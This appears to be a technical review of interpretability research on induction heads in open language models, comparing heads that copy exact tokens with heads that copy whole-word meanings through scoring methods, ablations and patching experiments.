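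Over the same period, some copying scores rose from 200 steps, while others began to fall at around 1,000 steps. Ren and colleagues suggest that copying helps the model get the format right but can later interfere with finding the correct answer. This is a reasonable guess, also based on timing.

### Induction or recall

A head that reliably promotes "writing" when it attends to "pen" may not be doing induction. An induction head promotes [B] because of what came earlier in the text, but a head can also store a relation in its output matrix. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified heads in GPT-2 medium whose weights map a country to its capital or language. Such a head would promote "Paris" when it attends to "France" even in a text that never mentions Paris. If Paris appears in the text, this promotion counts toward the head's relation index.

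The letters rule out this kind of recall for the entity relations, but not for the grammatical relations, where the model saw real words and a head could associate "drive" with "car" from training alone. One way to distinguish recall from following the text would be to use a passage in which someone uses a pen for stirring paint and later does some writing by hand. In response to "pen", a head that follows the text should raise "stirring", while one that recalls a stored association should raise "writing".

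Other papers classify such heads differently. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes heads that output "vehicle" from "car", but calls them predicting heads and lists them separately from induction heads. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups semantic induction heads with those that identify information in the context, and ordinary induction heads with those that reason with it. Feucht and colleagues find their concept induction heads by testing for the copying of multi-token words, and distinguish them from heads that encode relations.

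Luger and colleagues, by contrast, count induction on semantic relations as a "fuzzier" version of induction. But in the kinship heads they found, the relation is between the two words being matched. When the current word is "aunt", a head that matches it with an earlier "uncle" and copies literally would promote whatever came after "uncle", whereas a semantic induction head in the 2024 sense would attend to "uncle" and promote "aunt".

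## 2025: how heads that copy whole words were found

The relation index of Ren and colleagues could not handle multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues built their 2025 search around such words, looking for heads that copy a word like w|ax|wing (the bars separate tokens) as a unit. They called these concept induction heads. The term "dual-route" in their title comes from a psychological model of reading, in which one route turns letters into sounds and another goes straight from a printed word to its meaning.

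A head can copy a whole word in one step only if the whole word is available at one position. Research from 2024 suggested that it is available at the word's last token.

### Word meaning collects at the last token

A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Space" the text could still be about the Space Needle or a space station. The last token of a name is the first position where the model has processed the whole name, and earlier studies of factual recall had found that models gather information about a subject at that position.

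In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear probes for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two open models from Meta. Linear probes are simple classifiers, and these took the vector at one position and predicted a nearby token, such as the current one or the one before it. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Accuracy did not drop this way at other positions, even at earlier tokens of the same name. The researchers suggest that a model may overwrite "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*.

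This evidence is indirect, because a failed probe shows that a token's identity has become hard to read from the vector, but not what has replaced it. The effect was also an unreliable guide to which sequences a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences by how far the probes' predictions fell between layers 1 and 9, and used the scores to divide Wikipedia articles into likely units. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the multi-token sequences they recovered were words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b the figure was about 5%, though some of the others, such as "gold medalists", are plausible units too.

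Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token holds the word. They took the vector at a word's last token from one of the model's layers and inserted it as an input into a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7b, the model wrote out all the tokens of the word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input before. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. In these cases, a head that copies whole words may have nothing complete to copy, or the vector may hold the word in a form that the first layer cannot use.

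*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) shows how a model puts a word together from its tokens. Busigin and Pinter split words that are normally one token and compared the result with the model's own vector for the intact word. Llama-2-7b reconstructs "poor" well from po|or but reconstructs "error" badly from err|or. When they patched the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final vector came to resemble the one for "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. In pairs that shared their first token but not their second, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. So the attention heads bring in a signal about the earlier token, and the MLP combines that signal with the last token.

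Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labor in twelve models, always within roughly the first third of the layers. Their method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it cannot test the rare words and names that always take several tokens, which matter most here.

### Looking one token further ahead

If the vector at "wing" represents the whole of "waxwing", a head could copy the word by attending to that position alone. Such a head is hard to tell apart from a token induction head, because both make "w", the first token of the word, more likely to come next.

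Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each head's effect on the second token. A model that copies the meaning of "waxwing" has to turn it back into the tokens w|ax|wing, so a head that carries the whole word should also help predict "ax", while a head that carries only the next token should not. They tested this with a pair of prompts.

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
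| Clean | Random tokens ending in "bar", then "waxwing" | The same random tokens, then "w" |
| Corrupted | Different random tokens | The same as in the clean prompt |

In the clean prompt, the second half repeats the first and breaks off inside the word. In the corrupted prompt, "waxwing" never appears, so the model has nothing to copy. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of one head at the second "bar", just before the word.
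2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, and replace the same head's output at "bar" with the saved one.
3. Move one position on, to "w", and record how much the replacement has changed the probability of "ax".
4. Repeat this for 1,024 words and names and average the changes.

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of words, $c_2$ the second token of a word $c$, and $a^{(l,h)}$ the saved output of head $h$ in layer $l$. The concept copying score is

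$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Bigl[P\bigl(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, with } a^{(l,h)} \text{ at "bar"}\bigr) - P\bigl(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Feucht (2026) sums up the idea in the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* as "patch at the same place, but look one token position ahead".

The patch affects only what the head writes at "bar". At "w", the head runs normally on a text that contains no "waxwing". If "ax" becomes more likely, the information about "ax" must have come from what the head wrote at "bar", before the model had started the word.

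The token copying score uses the same procedure with two changes. Random tokens $r_1 \ldots r_m$ take the place of the word, and the experimenter measures the first of them at the patched position itself:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Bigl[P\bigl(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, with } a^{(l,h)} \text{ at "bar"}\bigr) - P\bigl(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

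Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of random strings. Both scores measure an effect on the model's final prediction, unlike the older copying score of Olsson and colleagues.

Late heads are at a disadvantage in the search for concept heads but not in the search for token heads, and the reason has little to do with meaning. A head that promotes $r_1$ can act directly on the prediction at its own position. A head that promotes $c_2$ writes its output at "bar", and some later attention layer has to move that information to "w". A head in the last layer therefore cannot get a concept copying score above zero, and heads shortly before it have few later layers that could move their output.

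### Where the two kinds of head attend

The copying scores do not depend on where a head attends, so attention provides a separate check. Token induction heads should attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads should attend to the last token of the next word, where the model stores that word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane", in which Llama-2-7b splits the last word into window|p|ane. The prompt contains the full phrase, then repeats it up to the "the" before "windowpane". At that point, the top token heads attend to "window" and the top concept heads attend to "ane".

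To measure this over many words, they insert a word after a string of random tokens, repeat the random tokens, and stop just before the word would come again. The last-token matching score is the average attention from this final position, written $x'_n$, to the last token of the word, $c_m$:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n,\, c_m]$$

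The next-token matching score is the average attention from the same position to $r_1$, when random tokens take the place of the word. It is essentially the prefix-matching score under another name. Both scores use value-weighted attention, which combines the attention weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the value vector $v_j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

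In an invented example, a head puts 80% of its attention on the start of the text, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 20% on "ane", where it has length 1. The products are 0.08 and 0.20, so "ane" gets 71% of the value-weighted attention. Without this weighting, the head would look almost inactive.

In Llama-2-7b, the top token copying heads mostly have high next-token scores, and the top concept copying heads mostly have high last-token scores. Across heads, the token copying score correlates with next-token matching at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlates with last-token matching at 0.44. The other three models also show significant correlations. These correlations are moderate; at 0.44, one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some spread is expected because a head may treat an earlier token as the end of the word. For example, a model may already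 have predicted the word after "window|p", and some heads divide their attention among a word's tokens.

The matching step is not yet fully understood. An exact induction head finds its target because the target carries information about the token just before it. A concept head attends from "bar" to "wing", but the token before "wing" is "ax". For the same method to work, "wing" must carry information about the token that came before the whole word. Feucht and colleagues do not trace how this happens.

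In both the copying and matching tests, the text before the word repeats exactly, so a head can find "waxwing" by matching an identical "bar", without comparing anything by meaning. The 2022 pattern-matching test instead required the head to match by category, but only to copy a label literally. The 2025 scores measure what a head copies, and a head that is poor at fuzzy matching could still do well on them.

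### The results in four models

Feucht and colleagues ranked every head in four open models of similar size, first by concept copying score and then by token copying score. Concept copying heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token copying heads are more scattered and more likely to appear in late layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and the leading token heads include ones in layers 9, 18 and 21.

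| Model | Training tokens | Correlation between the two copying scores | Overlap among the top heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Negative | Small |
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | None | Small |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Negative | Larger than in the Llama models |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Negative | Larger than in the Llama models |

They conclude that copying tokens and copying concepts are two distinct roles. Some overlap is compatible with this, because two unrelated rankings of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads would share about four of their top 64 by chance. If the same heads did both jobs, the two scores should correlate strongly and positively, but they do not in any of the four models.

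The difference in layers is harder to interpret. Models assemble words in early layers, so it makes sense that heads that copy words come soon after. But the concept score depends on later layers to pass the information on, so it would favor earlier heads even if concept heads were spread evenly through the model. The last-token matching score does not have this bias, so the finding would be better supported if heads with high last-token scores were also rare in late layers.

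A few heads in each model seem to copy both tokens and whole words. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b (head 2 in layer 11) has the third-highest token copying score, yet it also attends to "ane" in the windowpane example. Head 13.23 is a concept copying head with a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. This is close to the 2022 idea of one general mechanism, but seems to apply to only a minority of heads.

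*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used this work's ranking to pick the most causally relevant induction heads in Llama-2-7b, then studied them on sentences that repeat an item in a list of alternatives. The heads attended to the repeated item, and showed no such attention in the control sentences. This is evidence that the ranking also holds outside random strings, at least for repeated words.

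### Whole words or just the next two tokens

A head might raise the probability of "ax" because it copies the next two tokens whether or not they form part of a word. To check, Feucht and colleagues also measured how much heads raised the probability of the second token in random strings. Some heads did raise it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for the second token of a name. They take this as preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units.

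"Preliminary" is the right word, because the comparison is not quite fair. After the first token of a well-known name, the second is often fairly likely already, whereas the second token of a random string almost never is. This affects a score based on probabilities. If a head adds 0.1 to a token's logit, a starting probability of 0.01 rises by about 0.001, but a starting probability of 0.0001 rises by only about 0.00001. A head that raised the logits equally for names and random strings could therefore appear to favor names. Comparing changes in logits instead would mostly avoid this problem.

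Two-token names cause another difficulty, because the second token is also the last. A head that attended to the ends of names and copied the last token would raise $c_2$ without carrying the rest of the name. The random strings do not rule this out, because they have no word endings to attend to. A three-token word like "waxwing" is a better test, since its second token, "ax", is in the middle, and results for words of three or more tokens alone would show whether this matters. Experiments that patch concept heads between languages are also relevant, because a literally copied token would stay in its original script.

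### Very small effects

Concept copying scores are tiny, and no single head comes close to making the model copy a word. Head 14.1 has the highest score in Llama-2-7b, at 0.0011, which means that patching it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The next head's score is about a tenth as high.

Heads with small effects may still be important, because the test patches one head at a time into a text where all the others have found nothing. If many heads normally work together, each will seem weak alone. Feucht says that the concept heads do appear to work together, and later experiments usually patch or remove dozens at once. But the small effects make the ranking less certain, since many heads below the first few places score close to zero and a different sample of names might reorder them.

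Head 14.1 is so far above the rest that it can strongly influence a linear correlation, so the figure of 0.44 would be more convincing if it held up without that head. The comparison with random strings also depends on the largest effect in each model. In Llama-2-7b, a third of head 14.1's effect would still be larger than the effect of any other concept head.

The best evidence that the lower places in the ranking mean something comes from a follow-up. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the output matrices of the top 80 heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b. They added up the matrices for each group and applied the sum to the vectors of individual words:

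$$L = \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{top } 80} W_{OV}^{(l,h)}$$

If the concept heads read meaning from a vector, then applying $L$ should keep the meaning and discard much of the rest. One test used analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. On capital cities, the original vectors gave the right answer 47% of the time, while the vectors transformed by the concept heads gave it 80% of the time. The token heads worked best when the analogy depended on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either group, perhaps because a plural changes both meaning and spelling.

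Neither one dominant head nor random noise in the rankings would explain why the token heads do better on spelling. The result also does not depend on probabilities after a patch, so it avoids the problem with starting probabilities. However, the nearest word could only come from the words in the same task, which makes the test easier than free recall. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the chosen heads also did no better than the sum of all heads in the model.

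### Names as a stand-in for words

The "concepts" in these tests are mostly named entities. Feucht and colleagues drew them from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements about subjects such as the bassist Paul Chambers. Such a name is made up of ordinary words, and its second token may be a whole surname. In "waxwing", by contrast, "ax" has nothing to do with the bird.

They justify the choice with the 2024 finding that token erasure looks similar for names and multi-token words. This is reasonable for the Llama models, but the 2024 study did not include OLMo or Pythia. It also covered only English text and known entities, so it doesn't show whether a made-up name would behave the same way. Repeating the ranking with common nouns and verbs that take three or four tokens would test the assumption directly.

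The four measures have different weaknesses, so a head is more reliably identified when it scores well on both a copying test and the corresponding attention test than when it does well on only one.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token copying | A head that makes the next random token more likely is copying it | Patching each head in turn, on repeated random tokens | Heads that have an effect only in combination with others |
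| Concept copying | A head that raises a word's second token carries the whole word | Patching each head in turn, on words of at least two tokens | Heads in the last layer, and heads that copy only single-token words |
| Next-token matching | A head that attends to the next token will copy it | Attention weights and value vectors on repeated random tokens | What the head writes, and any matching by meaning |
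| Last-token matching | The model stores a word's meaning at its last token | Attention weights and value vectors, and known word boundaries | What the head writes, and heads that spread their attention over a word |

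## 2025 to 2026: what models lose when each kind of head is removed

Feucht and colleagues claim that their two rankings pick out different heads and that the two sets of heads work independently. In their dual-route model, a language model copies text through token heads and concept heads in parallel. If they are right, a model that loses one set of heads should keep the abilities that the other set supports.

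### The analogy with reading

The reasoning comes from the psychological model of reading that gave the dual-route model its name. In that model, readers can sound out even invented words, but can use the whole-word route only for familiar ones. In 1966 the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a man who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still get from a printed word to its meaning, but not to its sound or spelling, a condition known as deep dyslexia. Marshall and Newcombe later described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people have to sound out a word before they can read it.

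A model without token heads should still be able to copy a text's meaning, but not its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues describe removing these heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia", an analogy in which tokens correspond to letters.

The comparison is a little loose. According to *Contribution of the Cognitive Approach to Language Assessment to the Differential Diagnosis*, a review of how clinicians assess progressive language loss, damage to the sounding-out route alone causes phonological dyslexia, in which people read familiar words fairly well but have trouble with invented ones. Reading "canary" as "parrot" requires further damage, because an intact whole-word route should produce the right word. So if a model without token heads fails on nonsense but still copies English words, it resembles a patient with phonological dyslexia. To resemble the patient of 1966, it would have to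 replace words with others of similar meaning.

### Ten words and a parallel list

The main experiment uses two numbered lists. The first has ten words in a language such as French, and the second gives the English translations of the first nine. The prompt ends with "10.", and the model has to supply the last translation.

Feucht and colleagues built such prompts from word pairs in five languages, and similar ones for synonyms, antonyms, uppercase and title case. In two further tasks, the second list repeats the first, using English words in one task and nonsense made of random tokens, such as "comes look", in the other. Each task has 1,024 prompts. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right, so the researchers left out pairs whose two words start with the same token. Otherwise, literal copying could be mistaken for translation.

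They then mean-ablated the top $k$ heads in each of the two rankings, for increasing values of $k$, and plotted accuracy relative to the intact model. The table describes the curves for Llama-2-7b in words.

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense copying | Fails | Little affected |
| English copying | Stays high | Stays high |
| Uppercase and title case | Stay high | Stay high |
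| Translation | Largely survives | Drops sharply |
| Synonyms | Largely survive | Drop sharply |
| Antonyms | Largely survive | Drop sharply |

As more token heads were removed, accuracy fell much faster on nonsense copying than on the tasks that depend on meaning. With concept heads, the accuracy gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest after 80 were removed, about 8% of the model's 1,024 heads.

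In the table, the drop in translation without the concept heads is more surprising and informative than the drop in nonsense copying without the token heads. Feucht and colleagues had picked the token heads for their effect on copying random tokens, so removing them was bound to hurt nonsense copying. They had picked the concept heads for raising the probability of the second token of a repeated name, but these heads also matter for the first token of a word in another language. This is good evidence that the concept ranking identified heads with a more general role than the one it tested.

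The experiment provides less evidence about how heads find the word to copy. Both lists have "10." before the tenth word, so a head can locate the French word by exact matching, and only the copying has to involve meaning.

### What a double dissociation can show

Removing concept heads hurts translation, while removing token heads hurts nonsense copying more than translation. The first result alone could be explained by translation being harder than copying, since any damage affects the harder task first, but difficulty can't explain both results. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual inference that if damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second area does the reverse, the two areas are relatively independent in function.

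A double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate parts than it seems, because researchers have produced double dissociations in simulated reading networks that have no separate part for either ability. In one such network, damage to one set of connections mainly impaired abstract words and damage to another mainly impaired concrete words, though random damage to either set could produce either problem. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that a double dissociation cannot by itself reveal separate modules, but that even a single dissociation can be valuable when it rules out models that cannot reproduce it.

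The Llama-2-7b result rules out the simplest version of the 2022 proposal, in which the same heads perform exact and approximate copying to the same degree, but it does not show that there are two kinds of heads.

Removing heads can produce a clean double dissociation even when the heads form a single continuum. Suppose a model has 100 heads that each do the same amount of copying, split between tokens and whole words, and that the token share rises evenly from 0% in the first head to 100% in the last. Removing the 20 heads with the largest token shares takes away about 36% of the model's token copying but only about 4% of its word copying. Removing the 20 heads at the other end does the opposite. The two copying abilities would also be negatively correlated across heads, as the two copying scores are in three of the four models. To tell two kinds of head from a continuum, one has to check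 whether heads that do similar amounts of both are rare.

English copying survives either ablation. Feucht and colleagues say this is because either route can do the copying. That is plausible, but a ranking of single heads may miss part of a route. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, five heads that pass the usual behavioral test account for 60.8% of the model's gain from seeing random tokens repeated. Freezing the outputs of a group of thirty heads, identified from the weights alone, destroyed 94.7% of the gain, against a median of 1.9% for comparable random groups. The additional heads had almost no effect individually.

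If the 2025 rankings have similar gaps, English copying might survive the loss of the top token heads partly because other token heads remain. Removing the top token heads and the top concept heads together would help settle this. If the dual-route account is right, English copying should then collapse, even though it survives the loss of either set alone.

### Paraphrasing in place of copying

Feucht and colleagues showed each model a passage twice, removed its top 32 token heads and had it start the passage again, writing freely. The prose passage was a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. With all its heads in place, Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. With the 32 heads removed, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times", and it left out "not without pleasure".

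They also tried a short Python program, a loop that goes through a list called `bar` and appends every item at an even position to a new list. Without its token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line:

```python
foo = [bar[i] for i in range(len(bar)) if i % 2 == 0]
```

The new version reorders the parts and drops the call to `append`, but gives the same result. A failing token-by-token copier seems unlikely to produce this by accident.

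Only Llama-3-8b's version of the program was equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7b also produced a list comprehension, but it flattens nested lists and tests an undefined variable. On the prose, OLMo-2-7b began "I have read his lines again", so the narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of the comments on them. Pythia-6.9b strayed furthest and had the narrator find the comments generally true and agree with them. When the researchers removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening, Pythia-6.9b copied most of the sentence word for word.

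These are single samples, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it was a "sweet spot" where the models paraphrase but still copy. They did not count how often a damaged model preserves the meaning of a passage. Some of the changes could also come from ordinary prediction where copying is weak, since "comments on" is more common in English than "comments to". But prediction alone is unlikely to produce "opalescent", which survives in the output of both Llama-2-7b and OLMo-2-7b. Those models can still reproduce rare words, through concept heads or the remaining token heads.

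Despite their good scores on English copying, the damaged models also had trouble copying when they wrote freely. Feucht and colleagues showed them a numbered list of ten English words twice and let them write it out again. Llama-3-8b reproduced the words without their numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of them and repeated phrases like "English to French". In the scored task, the prompt gives nine correct answers before the model has to produce one, which makes it much easier to keep copying.

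In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in another model, Qwen3-8B, without removing any heads. They named a person in each prompt and then asked for the name. They blocked attention to the name from the words around it, but not from the position where the model writes its answer. Almost half the time, the model answered with a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell".

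Copying the exact name therefore requires something that identifying the person does not. The experiment doesn't show which heads provide it, and "George" may partly reflect a learned association between the two names. In two of the five prompt formats, however, the model often gave the wrong name or no name. In those formats, the intervention had reduced the answering position's own attention to the name. When the researchers restored that attention, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again.

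### Models and words that fit less well

Of the four models, Llama-2-7b shows the clearest separation between the two kinds of heads. Llama-3-8b behaves similarly, except that its uppercase and title-case tasks seem to use both. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying, which should not depend on them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two sets of heads overlap more in this model, and their counts of shared heads support this.

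Pythia-6.9b is the most serious exception. Removing its token heads hurts performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but affects English copying and the capitalization tasks relatively little. This is nearly the reverse of what the dual-route model predicts, which is that tasks based on meaning should survive. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they guess that Pythia was trained on too little text (0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others) and that its two kinds of induction are still "somewhat fused".

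Copies of OLMo-2-7b saved during training provide some support for this guess. Several of the model's top concept heads had high token copying scores early on, before they became concept heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. The amount of training also can't fully explain the overlap, because OLMo-2-7b saw twice as much text as Llama-2-7b and still has more overlap. A fairer test would repeat the ablations on the copy of OLMo-2-7b saved after 0.3 trillion tokens. If the guess is right, removing the token heads should hurt translation at that stage but not later in training.

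The separation also depends on how many tokens a word has. Feucht and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama-2-7b with 256 prompts per task, grouping words by token count. Removing concept heads damaged translation less for single-token French words than for those of two or three tokens. The researchers suggest that token heads can help translate single-token words.

An older proposal holds that the same heads both copy the next token and pass on its meaning. The case against it is strongest for words that the tokenizer splits. When a word is a single token, the next token is also the next word, so a head that copies it could also pass on its meaning.

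The exceptions fit a continuum at least as well as two separate routes. Each of the four models has a few heads that appear to do both jobs, and the degree of separation varies across models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) adds evidence from a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, another open model. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Excluding attention to the default positions heads use when there is nothing to retrieve, only one head came close to performing a single operation, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave 23% of its attention to its main operation.

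Oskin's census covers ordinary prose from novels, so it shows what heads do most of the time. It does not measure what they write or what the model loses without them, and it has no category for attending to the end of a multi-token word. A head could spend little of its attention on copying words and still be vital when a word needs copying. But the census makes it unlikely that many heads are strict specialists, and mean ablation removes everything text-specific that a mixed head does.

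### Pronouns and competing routes

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied the split between concept-level and token-level copying to a task that models often fail. A prompt might refer to a technician as "he" and then to a customer as "she", before asking for the pronoun in another sentence about the technician. A model can answer correctly by retrieving the occupation together with its pronoun, which Trinley and colleagues regard as concept-level copying. If it instead repeats the latest pronoun, which they regard as token-level copying, it gets the answer wrong.

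They scored the heads themselves instead of using the rankings of Feucht and colleagues. They made pairs of prompts with the two introductory sentences in opposite orders, patched each head's output from one prompt into the other, and recorded the change in the probability of a chosen pronoun. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, adding one head at a time to the zeroed set, and measured accuracy on 50 new examples of each kind.

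| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy before → after | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
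| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

(Two of the differences that the paper prints beside these accuracies do not match them. For the token-level heads, it gives +0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.36 for OLMo-2-7B, where the accuracies imply +0.28 and −0.26.)

Removing the concept-level heads had a large effect in three of the six models, while removing the same number of random heads never caused a drop of more than 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was no larger than with random heads. Trinley and colleagues conclude that a few heads carry the concept-level route in most models, while token-level copying is spread over many heads with small effects. They also conclude that the routes compete, because removing token-level heads made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B more accurate. But a single head accounted for the whole improvement in Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to reconcile with token-level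 copying being spread over many heads.

It is also doubtful whether the patching test finds the kinds of heads it is meant to find. In the concept-level test, "he" is the right answer in both prompts of a pair. A head that retrieved the technician's pronoun equally well from both would produce nearly the same output each time, so patching it would change almost nothing and its score would be near zero. The heads that score well must respond to the order of the sentences, which one would not expect of a head that carries the occupation and pronoun as a unit.

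The evidence for competition has a related weakness. The ablation uses the clean prompt, and in the published example for the token-level test, the most recent pronoun in that prompt is the technician's own. Repeating it would give the right answer, so it is unclear why removing heads that repeat the most recent pronoun should make a model more accurate.

The ablations show that a small group of heads can be crucial for choosing a pronoun, but not that these are concept induction heads in the 2025 sense. The pronouns are all single tokens, for which Feucht and colleagues found the weakest separation, and the "concept" here is a link between two words in the prompt rather than the meaning of a single word.

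### Repeating "France"

*France or Spain or Germany or France*, a study of repeated alternatives, did use heads from the 2025 work. Its title sounds redundant until the context gives a reason to mention France twice. For example, someone may be choosing between studying philosophy, in either France or Spain, and studying mathematics, in either Germany or France. After such a context, 72.3% of people completed a second sentence with the repeated item, compared with 28.2% after a plain list. The larger language models in the study showed the same contrast.

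Patching helped explain how a model can treat two mentions of the same word differently. The prompts linked the first "France" to physics and the second to mathematics, then mentioned France again without saying which was meant. Replacing the vector at this third "France" with the vector from either earlier mention made the model more likely to continue with that mention's subject. The vector at a repeated word therefore holds information from its context as well as the word's identity and general meaning.

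The study then looked at nine induction heads in Llama-2-7b. They attended most strongly to the repeated country when the second pair came in the same order both times, as in "Germany or France", and much less when the earlier sentence had "France or Germany". Token heads would be expected to depend on word order in this way. But concept heads could also be contributing, because the study removed no heads, did not compare the two kinds, and used only single-token items.

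## 2025: whether the copied signal carries meaning or the task

Llama-2-7b translates badly without its concept heads, but that alone does not show what the heads supply. To find out, Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of chosen heads from one translation prompt to another and checked which part of the answer changed. They adapted the method from an earlier study that moved a model's whole state.

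### Separating a word from its language

In the earlier study, *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b two prompts, each with five worked examples. In one, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the other, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They saved the vector at the last position of the book prompt after a given layer, put it in the same place in the lemon prompt and let the model answer.

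| Layer of the patch | Answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Until layer 11, the last position holds nothing specific to the book prompt's translation, so the patch changes nothing. From layer 12 it holds the output language, and a few layers later it also holds the word. The model therefore settles the language before the word, at least in this task. (Dumas and colleagues note that another group found the opposite order when models recall facts.)

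The patch never produced "book" in Chinese, which would have shown that a model can combine a word from one prompt with a language from another. At the last position, a patch at a layer late enough to carry over the word also carries over Italian. Dumas and colleagues instead patched earlier in the text, at the last token of the word to be translated. When they replaced the vectors for "lemon" with those for "book", the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

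This could still happen if the model stored "book" as a specifically German word and had a separate procedure for turning German into Chinese. To test this, they averaged the vectors for the same word from five prompts with different input and output languages. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a meaning $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ that depends on the language. The average then keeps the meaning intact:

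$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging the vectors from prompts in different languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than using a single prompt's vectors. If meaning and language were entangled, the average would have mixed five different things, and the translation should have got worse. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so mixing the languages must have helped. The same improvement appeared in several other models.

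The experiment used very simple words, as Dumas and colleagues point out, and left out words that exist in only one language. It shows that languages share a representation, but that representation could still be closer to English than to Chinese.

### Patching only the concept heads

Feucht and colleagues went back to the last position but replaced only the outputs of the top concept heads. In one example, they took these outputs from a prompt that translates the Spanish *niño* ("child") into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They repeated the patch at each of the ten tokens the model generated, and the model wrote 孩子, the Chinese for "child".

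At this position, the whole vector carries both the word's meaning and the language, while the concept heads carry only the meaning. A head that copied tokens literally would have promoted pieces of *niño*, so the result also answers the concern that concept heads might only copy the last token of a name.

The patch worked best with about 80 heads. Removing about 80 concept heads had also produced the widest gap between translation and nonsense copying, so two different experiments suggest a set of about the same size.

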